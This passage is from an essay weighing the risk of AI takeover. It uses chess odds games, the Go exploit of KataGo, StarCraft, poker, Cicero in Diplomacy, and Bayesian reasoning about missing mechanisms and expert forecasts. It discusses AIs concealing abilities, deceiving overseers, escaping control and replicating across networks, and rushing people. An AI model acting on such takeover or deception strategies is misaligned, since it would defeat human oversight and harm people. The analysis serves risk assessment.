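Nakamura, one of the world's best players at blitz (games of a few minutes), scored better at knight odds than his peers had. Players in the world's top 50 had taken only 4% of the points from 80 earlier games and won none, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all," Nakamura said of the games, as quoted in Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. He expected an extra rook to help much more than it did and was surprised to lose that match as well, Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.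 He tied only the match in which the bot played without its queen, in even faster games.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. With three minutes each and no extra time per move, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) still failed. After several days, Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 points to 14, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25, and nobody else came close. The players found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, but beating the bot took more than 70 moves on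 average.

In the discussion of Kaufman (2026), *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Chris Whittington argues forcefully that blitz proves little because everyone blunders at that speed, and he asks for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman largely agrees and expects the bots to perform several hundred rating points worse in long games.

The November 2025 event in the table, held in Jerusalem, partly answers Whittington. The players had an hour and a half each, prize money for wins and draws, and supervision that ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on one computer. It scored 22 out of 31 points against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates its performance rating as 2321, high enough for a master's title below international master. Every human winner scored at least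 97% for accuracy in a computer's analysis, while some players with 90–92% lost. Leela gradually reduced its deficit until one serious error by its opponent made the game close. Kaufman's project estimates that Leela, playing at this speed, would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

Most of these figures come from people who work on the bots, but anyone can look up the games on Lichess, the website where they were played. By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games there, 698,000 of them without a queen. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs results for the bot that gives up two or more pieces. It compares playing this bot to playing chess while tired, and finds that the bot overcomes its handicap more often than not.

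The Lichess data probably exaggerate the bot's strength, and the author estimates the error at perhaps a couple of hundred points. The author won slightly more games than the graphs predicted. One person played over a thousand games and distorted a whole rating band, and there were too few strong players to measure some of the smaller handicaps directly. People also choose their own handicap and decide when to stop, so the players are not a random sample. The data are still good evidence that the bot often wins from far behind, but they don't reliably show how large a handicap it can overcome.

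### Why an amateur won and grandmasters lost

An amateur easily beat Stockfish when it played without a queen, while most of the masters who tried could not beat Leela when it had given up its queen for a knight. The difference in thinking time explains part of this, but much of it comes from the assumptions about the opponent built into each engine.

Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will make the best possible replies. Against such replies, a side without its queen will lose whatever it plays. The assumption also leaves the engine no reason to set traps, since the best reply would avoid them. This approach works well against an equal opponent but misses opportunities against a beginner.

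Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows the effect in an experiment with Leela itself. The engine explores a tree of possible continuations and spends more time on the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. A longer search therefore finds the right answer to each trap, and the engine drops the trap. Joshi changed what happens on the opponent's turns. After a small number of visits to a position, the program stops improving the opponent's replies and keeps sampling from the mixture it has found so far, mistakes included. It goes on searching for its own best moves as before. Joshi then tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

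| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more thinking eventually made the engine worse at winning from behind. With a weaker opponent in mind, it kept improving.

The odds bots also avoid exchanges, which titotal sought. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. A player in the forum discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* finds Stockfish without its queen "quite easy to beat", but finds a network that exploits human weaknesses much harder.

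In late 2024 the bot without a queen already performed at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time allowed. titotal's rating for slower games on Lichess was 1600. If 2000 is the right comparison, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about 9% instead of about 90%. The estimate is rough because the two ratings may not be on quite the same scale, but the reversal is too large for that to explain.

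So titotal's experiment measured how large a handicap protects an amateur from an engine that doesn't try to exploit amateurs. Against a better-prepared engine, the amateur needs a larger handicap. These engines have also improved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported that the bot that trades a queen for a knight played at about 2250 in early 2024, and Kaufman put it at about 2800 in March 2026. Part of the difference arises because the second figure is for faster games.

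titotal's wider point about the games still holds. There is always some handicap too large for any skill to overcome, and even the best odds bot would lose with only a king. But people are bad at guessing how large that handicap must be. Chess players thought for decades that a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any engine in a slow game, and Nakamura misjudged the rook handicap even after losing heavily with an extra knight. This should worry anyone who feels sure that humanity's head start over an AI is large enough.

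### From the board to the world

Chess has fixed rules, no secrets and only two players, and both know when the game has begun. A conflict with an AI would differ in all these respects, and most of the differences could help either side:

| Difference from chess | How it could help the AI | How it could help people |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed rules | It may find moves that nobody has considered | They can change laws, or cut off its electricity |
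| Hidden information | It can conceal its abilities and plans | They can test it and read its records |
| Alliances | It can persuade, pay or deceive human helpers | They can use weaker AIs that they trust |
| New technology | The better inventor gains more from it | They own nearly all the factories and laboratories |
| Size of the handicap | The gap shrinks as companies and armies come to rely on AI | At the start they have almost all the resources |
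| No announced start | It can wait until it is ready | If they notice early, they can act while it is weak |

titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal, new technology and the larger choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side. That is probably right on balance, although new technology takes time to build however clever its inventor. The handicap favours people, and it could be far larger than a queen. An extra 30% of resources would not be enough, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. But an AI that depended on people for its electricity and computers, with the world's armies against it, would be in a much worse position than any chess engine in these experiments. As titotal remarks, it is hard to outthink a missile that is flying towards your server farm.

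That picture depends on somebody noticing the AI in time. A reader of titotal's post replies that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile superintelligence would not reveal itself when it is weakest. The reply is strong if the AI is already superhuman at deception when it first has a motive to deceive. It is weaker if AIs get better at deception gradually, because some would then try to hide their aims before they were good at it. People could catch those AIs and would then know what to look for in later ones.

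People may notice that an AI is working against them and still fail to stop it. A chess player with an extra queen wants to win and can use the queen on any turn, but humanity's resources are divided among rival governments and companies that may disagree about whether they are in a contest with an AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4 while people can still shut it down, but in the race ending a committee decides to keep using it.

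A handicap also helps skilled players more. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. The value of humanity's advantages in a conflict with AI would likewise depend on how well people used them. If humanity is like titotal, a modest player who knows how to exchange pieces and protect a lead, its resources should help a lot. People who are more worried about AI tend to compare humanity to a small child who keeps forgetting the rules. Chess results can't settle which comparison is better, because in the real world humans have so far competed only with each other.

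Chess also differs from real conflict in that a fast thinker has to wait for a slow one to move. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AIs think 50 times as fast as people. The odds games suggest how much speed could matter. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in blitz against top players and 2321 in slower games in Jerusalem. The two groups of players were very different, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of about 600 points would turn an even match into odds of about 30 to 1. People would do better in a conflict that gave them time to think, so an AI would have reason to rush them.

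The odds bots, however, played hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans before they faced real ones. No AI can rehearse the overthrow of civilisation in the same way. It could practise parts of a takeover, such as persuading individuals or breaking into computers, and it might simulate the rest, but it could not check those simulations against a previous takeover. With only one attempt, it would have to allow for errors that a chess bot can discover by losing games.

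Finally, people might not have to win. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook match, Pablo Restrepo, a player with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three draws against the same bot. In the two longer games he blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth, in one of them for 125 moves, and the bot never broke through. Nakamura, a far better player who was trying to win, lost half of his 14 games. A stand-off in which an AI could not take control would be a good result for humanity, and aiming for one may be easier than trying to defeat the AI. However, a stand-off would not be final like a draw in chess, because it would last only until one side found a new weapon or the other grew careless.

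### Secrets, luck and more than two players

How far skill can take a player depends on the game. Any adult can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and Go leaves even more because its board is larger and its games are longer, so small gains can add up. One experienced player estimates that the Go program KataGo can give the world's best players a head start of three or four stones and still play them evenly. The world offers far more choices than Go, which suggests that intelligence would matter more there. But extra intelligence may help very little in some parts of the world, even complex ones. Nobody can predict the weather a year ahead, and a much more intelligent forecaster would not do much better.

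Go also provides a case of a weaker player beating a much stronger one. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was far better than any human. It won by drawing KataGo into a kind of encirclement that KataGo failed to recognise, and it was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. The following year Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.

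This is an exception to the second step of the argument, since KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the flaw. It is encouraging for people who test AI systems, because they too can probe a system many times before it is released. But KataGo did not learn between games, and the researchers needed a very large number of games to find the flaw. An AI already at large would be unlikely to give them so many chances, or to lose to the same trick 14 times.

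In StarCraft, a war game played in real time, players see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. In December 2018 it had beaten the professional Grzegorz Komincz five times in a row. A new version lost to him the next month, when he kept raiding its base and it kept marching its whole army home. So AlphaStar became very good despite hidden information, but it did not dominate the best humans as chess engines do.

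Poker adds luck, which matters a lot in a single contest. Suppose, for illustration, that the better of two players wins 55% of hands. That player has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 hands, and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. A takeover that depended on a single gamble would be more like one hand, which the weaker side could win by luck. One that consisted of many small gains in money, access and influence, as in Karnofsky's sketch or in gradual disempowerment, would be more like the thousand hands. People's confidence in a chess champion therefore applies better to slow scenarios than to sudden ones, provided that the losing side doesn't notice the trend.

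Diplomacy is the game closest to politics. Its seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero entered an online league and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game, with over twice the average score. It played anonymously, and its opponents showed little sign of suspecting it was a machine. This is evidence that an AI can win human allies by talking to them, but a game between strangers doesn't test whether it could win them as easily if they knew it was an AI and knew what they stood to lose.

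## If no one can say how it would happen, is that evidence against the risk?

The beginner in the chess argument cannot say how the champion will win, but could easily set up a dozen positions in which the champion has won. Nobody doubts that checkmate is possible. With AI, people disagree about whether a workable route exists, so someone who asks "how exactly?" may want only one example. If capable people look for such a route and cannot find one, that is evidence against the risk, and it is stronger the more likely they were to find a route if one existed.

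### The demand for a mechanism

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and reason from general principles instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explain why a superintelligence might ignore human welfare and be hard to contain. A well-known catalogue of AI risks offers only one high-level conjecture about how people would lose control, which is that a superintelligence would deceive them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper that an AI's aims could clash with ours, but leave "unspecified" how this would cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar say that accounts like these show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but don't help anyone decide what to do. They may even encourage delay, since a government that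 hears only general principles could reasonably wait for clearer signs.

Dubber and Lazar propose their own mechanism. A state builds an AI agent that can plan and carry out cyberattacks on electricity, fuel and water supplies. The agent escapes control, spreads copies of itself across many networks, and replaces the copies that defenders delete. These steps are specific enough to suggest specific countermeasures, which include dividing networks into separate segments, keeping manual controls at waterworks, and storing vital records on paper, a measure that a general argument about misaligned goals would be unlikely to suggest.

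Dubber and Lazar are complaining about missing guidance. They believe the risk is real and never say that a missing mechanism makes it unlikely. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also finds that the debate often lacks concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm, and tries to supply them for six kinds of risk.

A forum essay that builds on Dubber and Lazar's paper is more critical of arguments that leave out the details. It describes a familiar exchange in which someone suggests that AI could kill everyone with nanobots, someone else explains why this is not very plausible, and the first person replies that the details were never the point. The exchange then repeats with another weapon. The essay argues that this happens because many people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That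 makes a superintelligence powerful by definition, so nobody needs to ask how it would get past practical obstacles.

This can support a stronger argument than either the paper or the essay makes. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the case for the risk has to rest on reasons to think one could happen, and a workable mechanism would be among the best. Clever people with strong motives to find one have been looking for about twenty years. If the mechanisms they propose keep failing on inspection, perhaps no workable one exists. And if someone still believes in the risk after every proposed mechanism has been refuted, the mechanisms seem to have contributed nothing to that belief.

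### Why a wrong guess proves little

The usual reply is that any particular guess about the route to catastrophe is almost certainly wrong, so we learn little by refuting it. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and nanobots account for one of those 20 percentage points. A proof that nanobots are impossible would lower their estimate to about 19%.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants a prediction, but it doesn't answer someone who wants an example. A locksmith who says a house is easy to break into can't know which window a burglar will choose, but can point to one with a broken catch. If the locksmith searched for a week and found no way in, the owner would be right to feel safer.

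Refuting some proposed routes can also be evidence against routes that nobody has examined yet. If ten proposals fail because each needs factories that the AI would not control, an eleventh will probably need them too. Refuting the ten should then lower the overall probability by more than the small shares those ten contributed. The additional reduction would be smaller if the ten had failed for unrelated reasons.

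### When not finding something counts

People make an argument from ignorance when they conclude that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks usually list this as a fallacy, and both sides of the AI debate can commit it. One side might argue that AI can't kill us because nobody has shown how it could, and the other that AI won't be safe because nobody has shown that it will be.

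Some arguments of this kind are good, however. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of someone who looks for lost keys on a bookshelf, sees only books, and concludes that the keys are somewhere else. This is sensible because keys on a bookshelf are easy to see. An equally quick look at a beach would give almost no evidence about whether the keys were in the sand.

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Suppose a person starts with a 20% probability that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe by some route if nobody prevents it. If the danger is not real, there is still a 10% chance that searchers will come up with a mechanism that is convincing but false. The remaining figure is the chance that they will find a convincing mechanism if the danger is real. The table shows what happens in 1,000 equally likely cases, with the danger real in 200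 of them:

| Chance of finding a mechanism if the danger is real | Danger real, search fails | Danger not real, search fails | Estimate after failure | Estimate after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% | 43% |
| 95% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% | 70% |

In the first row, the search fails in 860 cases, and the danger is real in 140 of them, or about 16%. In the second row, it fails in 730 cases, and the danger is real in only 10 of them, or about 1.4%. So a failed search can be weak evidence against the danger or can nearly rule it out, depending on the one number that differs between the rows. Two people who argue about whether a missing mechanism matters may disagree only about that number.

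The estimates after a successful search and a failed one, weighted by how often each occurs, must also average out to the original estimate. With the 30% figure, searchers succeed in 140 of the 1,000 cases and fail in 860, so the average is 0.14 × 43% + 0.86 × 16%, which is the original 20%. This holds for any figures, because someone who expected the search to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. Anyone who counts a good scenario as evidence for the risk must therefore count a failure to find one as some evidence against it.

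The two effects need not be the same size. Here success would raise the estimate by 23 points, while failure lowers it by only 4, because the person mostly expected failure. Someone who finds AI 2027 very persuasive and is only slightly troubled by the failure of other scenarios may therefore be consistent. The same rule applies to critics, so if no scenario, however good, could raise a critic's estimate, then bad scenarios can't lower it.

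Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example of someone breaking the rule. In February 1942 Earl Warren, a senior California official, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that they were saving their attack for later. Plotters might wait, but people who aren't plotting are even less likely to commit sabotage, so its absence was evidence against a plot.

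People come close to Warren's mistake when they treat our inability to imagine an AI's plan as a sign of how dangerous the AI is. Vingean uncertainty explains why we might fail to find a mechanism that exists, but at most this makes the failure uninformative. The failure can't be evidence for the danger, because searchers should fail at least as often when there is no mechanism to find. Any false mechanism that would convince people in a safe world could also convince them in a dangerous one.

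### How good has the search been?

Nobody has measured how likely it is that someone would have found a concrete story by now if the risk were real. That depends partly on how hard people have tried, and they have tried less than the fame of the subject suggests. People in the field give some ordinary reasons for the shortage of concrete stories. A detailed story takes a long time to write. Somebody with the right background will spot a mistake in it, and others may then hold the mistake against the author's whole view. It is also unclear what anyone would do with the finished story. In one of the more systematic attempts, Vermeer's search for ways that AI could cause extinction, three people examined three threats.

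More failed searches would be stronger evidence against the risk, but only if the searches differ. If five independent searches each had a 30% chance of success and all failed, the estimate would fall from 20% to under 7%. Searchers who read one another's work and share an ignorance of future AI systems are not independent. If all five miss the mechanism for the same reason, the last four failures add almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay near 16%.

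Geologists have a way to check whether a search was reliable. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes a dispute over when the Earth's plates began to move. Certain rocks seem to form only when one plate slides beneath another, and apart from a few doubtful finds, they are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Some geologists say the rocks existed but have since eroded. Robert Stern replies that other traces of moving plates survive from nearly two billion years ago. Since evidence survived from before and after the gap, he argues, it should have survived from the gap too, so he concludes that the plates were inactive in between.

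Researchers could do something similar for AI scenarios. They could take accidents and crises whose causes are now well understood, give experts only the information that was available beforehand, and ask them how a disaster might happen. The cases would have to be obscure enough that the experts didn't remember the outcome. The experts' failure to find a mechanism for AI would count against the theory if they described the true mechanism in most of these cases, but would mean little if they rarely did.

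Brewer also defends geologists who argue from missing rocks even when the evidence is weak. Their opponents then have to explain why the rocks are missing, and other people can test the explanations. It seems that demanding a mechanism can have the same effect in the AI debate. People who expect a catastrophe have to explain why nobody can describe it convincingly, and their answers are claims about the world that others can examine.

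### Secrets, surprises and standards of proof

One such answer is that good scenarios exist but people keep them private. Some people who worry about AI say they avoid the subject because they don't want to give anyone ideas, including future AIs that will learn from what people post online.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a precedent from nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, the leading American bomb designer, told the author John McPhee about one design that was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get.

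If searchers keep some of their findings secret, the lack of a published mechanism is weaker evidence against the risk. Suppose we start with a 20% estimate that the danger is real, and a search has a 60% chance of finding a convincing mechanism if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. If searchers publish everything they find, the lack of a published mechanism lowers the estimate to 10%. If they publish only one mechanism in three, whether it is true or false, the estimate falls only to 17%. A published mechanism is still as strong evidence as it would be without secrecy, because searchers here withhold true and false ones at the same rate.

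But anybody can claim to have a secret scenario. Taylor's remark was credible because Taylor had designed working bombs, and nobody has a comparable record with AI takeovers. A better test would be to show the withheld scenarios to a few sceptics in confidence and publish only their verdict.

Human foresight is limited even when nobody is hiding anything. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, and other people had already worked out the mechanism, but he still didn't believe it would work. Before 1938, when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, no one could have described the bomb in any detail.

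How much the lack of a known mechanism counts against the risk depends on the threat model. If the danger comes from a superintelligence that discovers new science, people have little hope of finding the mechanism in advance, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence against the risk. Karnofsky's human-level AIs, by assumption, can't think of much that people can't, so a long, unsuccessful search for ways they could win should count much more heavily against the risk from them. People who respond to the demand for a mechanism by appealing to an unimaginably clever AI are defending only the version of the risk that requires the most progress in AI.

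People also disagree about whether the search has failed. Nielsen thinks informed people disagree about artificial superintelligence largely because they have "differing thresholds for conviction" and differ in how comfortable they are with simple models. Climate scientists once disagreed for similar reasons. In the early twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

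Readers of AI 2027 disagree in this way. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI might go badly, calls the scenario much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden leap in ability. But the essay also says that recent experience has made the scenario less likely, and it expects warning signs before anything like it happens. One reader, who admitted to being biased, replied that AI 2027 is basically what is going to happen.

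Critics can choose any standard of proof, but their choice affects how strongly a failure to meet it counts against the risk. Suppose a critic demands a mechanism worked out so thoroughly that a false one would pass only once in a thousand tries, and a real one only 5% of the time. A success would then raise a 20% estimate of the risk to 93%, while a failure would lower it only to 19%. So a critic can't demand something close to proof and also treat its absence as strong evidence of safety.

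### The routes nobody has listed

Ruling out every known route would still leave the catch-all category, "some other way". Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, with 12 points for routes that people have described and 8 for routes they haven't. If researchers showed that every described route was impossible, the estimate would fall to about 9% (8 of the remaining 88 points). To lower it further, they would need evidence about routes that nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to test a possibility without knowing what it is.

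The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often face this problem without noticing. They rule out every theory on their list except one and accept the one that remains, but the theory that later scientists adopt was never on the list. Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives, and takes many examples from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Choosing by elimination is reliable only if the list is complete, and people are bad at judging whether it is, as the mechanics were with their pruned fault tree.

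Brown and Key's second example shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Mercury's orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers suspected that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was pulling on it. They searched and didn't find one. This was good evidence against Vulcan, since a planet large enough to cause the discrepancy should have been seen during eclipses or when it crossed the face of the sun. But the discrepancy was still real. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity, an explanation that nobody looking for a planet had considered.

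The list of routes to an AI catastrophe has been incomplete before. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that discussion usually concentrates on sudden, decisive events and often neglects gradual routes. Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Biologists were working towards parts of such organisms out of curiosity until 2024, when many of them publicly gave up the work and explained the danger. Someone who had carefully tried to rule out every biological route a few years earlier might well have missed this one.

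Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to catch. They can use a rule from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next catch is a new species is roughly the share of catches so far that belong to species seen only once. If 5 out of 50 scenarios each used a route that appeared in no other, the next scenario would have about a 10% chance of using a new route. The rule would be a rough guide at best for AI, because authors borrow from each other and because it estimates what the next author will imagine, which may have little to do with what an AI would do.

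There may also be ways for humanity to survive that nobody has listed. Dung raised this objection to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. There probably are possibilities we haven't thought of, but that doesn't favour either side unless someone explains why they should be mostly bad or mostly good.

### Worry and the difficulty of analysis

The risks people find most alarming also tend to be the hardest to study, which is suspicious. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why. Someone who first hears about a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being as bad as it sounds. If research could settle the matter, there would be about a 90% chance that the person ended up less worried. Scientists can do this kind of research on climate change because they have working models and a record of past temperature changes.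 For misaligned AI, they have analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may not resemble later ones. Worry about AI may therefore remain high mainly because nobody can do the research that would usually reduce it.

Garfinkel is right not to conclude that people should worry less. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a full investigation to settle the question has a 90% chance of dropping to about zero and a 10% chance of rising to near certainty. The average is still 10%, so expecting to be reassured later is no reason to lower the estimate now.

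The explanation does show how much depends on people's starting estimates. Garfinkel notices that some people seem to begin near 50% and ask for reasons to lower their estimate, while others begin low and ask for reasons to raise it. With the figures in the first row of the table, a failed search takes the first group from 50% to 44%, and takes someone who began at 2% to about 1.6%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 25 before the search and by slightly more after it. Unless searches are much better than that row assumes, failing to find a mechanism won't settle many arguments about AI.

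### Drifting continents and burning air

Both sides can find some support in the history of continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century, partly because Wegener could not say what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the tides and the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener was still right that the continents had drifted.

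The lack of a mechanism was only part of the reason geologists resisted continental drift. By about 1930 Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below carry the continents along, which is fairly close to the modern view, but few geologists changed their minds. Opinion shifted in the 1960s, when surveys found magnetic stripes on the sea floor that showed new crust spreading outwards from mid-ocean ridges. By the end of that decade most geologists accepted that the continents move, although they were still arguing about what drives the movement.

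Brewer tells a similar story about the large boulders scattered around England that don't match the local rock. By the late nineteenth century geologists largely agreed that ice had brought them, though not on how. In 1894 Henry Howorth asked why the supposed glacier had left no ridge of debris at its edge, and proposed that Danish pirates had used some of the stones as anchors. A defender of the ice sheet replied by quoting the geologist Dugald Bell's remark that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Two years later Bell himself used missing evidence to argue against a rival theory that the sea had covered the land. A sea that size, he said, would have left traces all over the country, and hardly anyone had found any. The two positions are consistent, because traces of a sea would have been much harder to miss than a ridge at the glacier's edge.

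Wegener's example gives only limited support to people who worry about AI without having a mechanism. Drifting continents and moving ice had left traces, so geologists could establish that something had happened before they knew how. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has left no such traces. Apart from general arguments and whatever can be learnt from the misbehaviour of present AI systems, a mechanism is most of what anyone could offer. Its absence therefore weakens the case for AI risk more than it weakened Wegener's.

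There are also opposite cases, in which people feared a disaster until somebody checked whether it could happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn off the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists pointed out that the Earth and much denser bodies have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at least as energetic.

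The argument from cosmic rays is unusually powerful because it doesn't depend on how such collisions might destroy a planet. It counts against black holes and equally against any other mechanism, including ones no physicist has imagined, so it leaves little probability for the catch-all. Nothing comparable exists for advanced AI, because it has not already occurred billions of times in nature without disaster.

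In both of these cases, people feared a specific mechanism, and physicists could rule it out because it was precise enough to calculate. Bethe's calculations could not have refuted a vague worry that atomic bombs might somehow end the world. Sceptics about AI therefore have their own reason to ask for concrete scenarios, because they can't refute a danger that nobody has described.

Calculations can be wrong as well. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. According to a passage that Garfinkel quotes, when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely low probability, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1%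 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

People can easily pick whichever of these stories suits their argument. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By his own account, Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People retell this story because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, but they rarely collect cases in which a famous scientist called something impossible and nothing further happened.

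People who think the fear of AI is overblown have their own favourite historical examples. Nielsen mentions two, the "population bomb" and the Y2K bug, which people expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000. Even Y2K is ambiguous, because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand. The quiet new year may show that their work succeeded rather than that the fear was silly.

For a fairer comparison, a historian could choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. She could take every danger that national science academies reviewed between, say, 1950 and 2000, record whether anyone had a convincing mechanism at the time, and then find out which dangers proved real. If 20 were real and someone had a convincing mechanism for 6 of them, the chance of having one for a real danger of that sort would be 30%. The same calculation for the dangers that proved unfounded would give the chance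 of a convincing but false mechanism.

The sample would still be biased in one respect, because no historian will ever record a case in which humanity died out. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this kind of bias with a fishing net whose holes are so large that small fish escape, so you can't tell from the catch whether the lake has small fish. The bias is tolerable here because the aim is to learn how often experts foresee a mechanism, and cases of dangerous drugs, dams and chemicals could show that without any cases of extinction. It would matter much more if someone used the same list to argue that feared catastrophes never happen.

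Some cases would be hard to score. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and they expected a gradual loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that a huge hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. The gases caused it, but the worst of the damage came from reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which Molina and Rowland had not considered. Their incomplete account had already led the United States, in 1978, to ban most spray cans containing the gases.

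## How much weight does expert judgement carry?

Most of the American officials who banned spray cans in 1978 could not check the chemistry of the ozone layer, so they relied on people who could. Someone who finds the arguments about AI hard to judge may want to do the same. Many experts have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but none of them has seen one, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

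### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to get better answers was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats. Some were domain experts who had worked on one of these threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other.

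Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team of their own kind, then joined a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on short-range questions, persuasive explanations, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates:

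| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

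Debate did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions.

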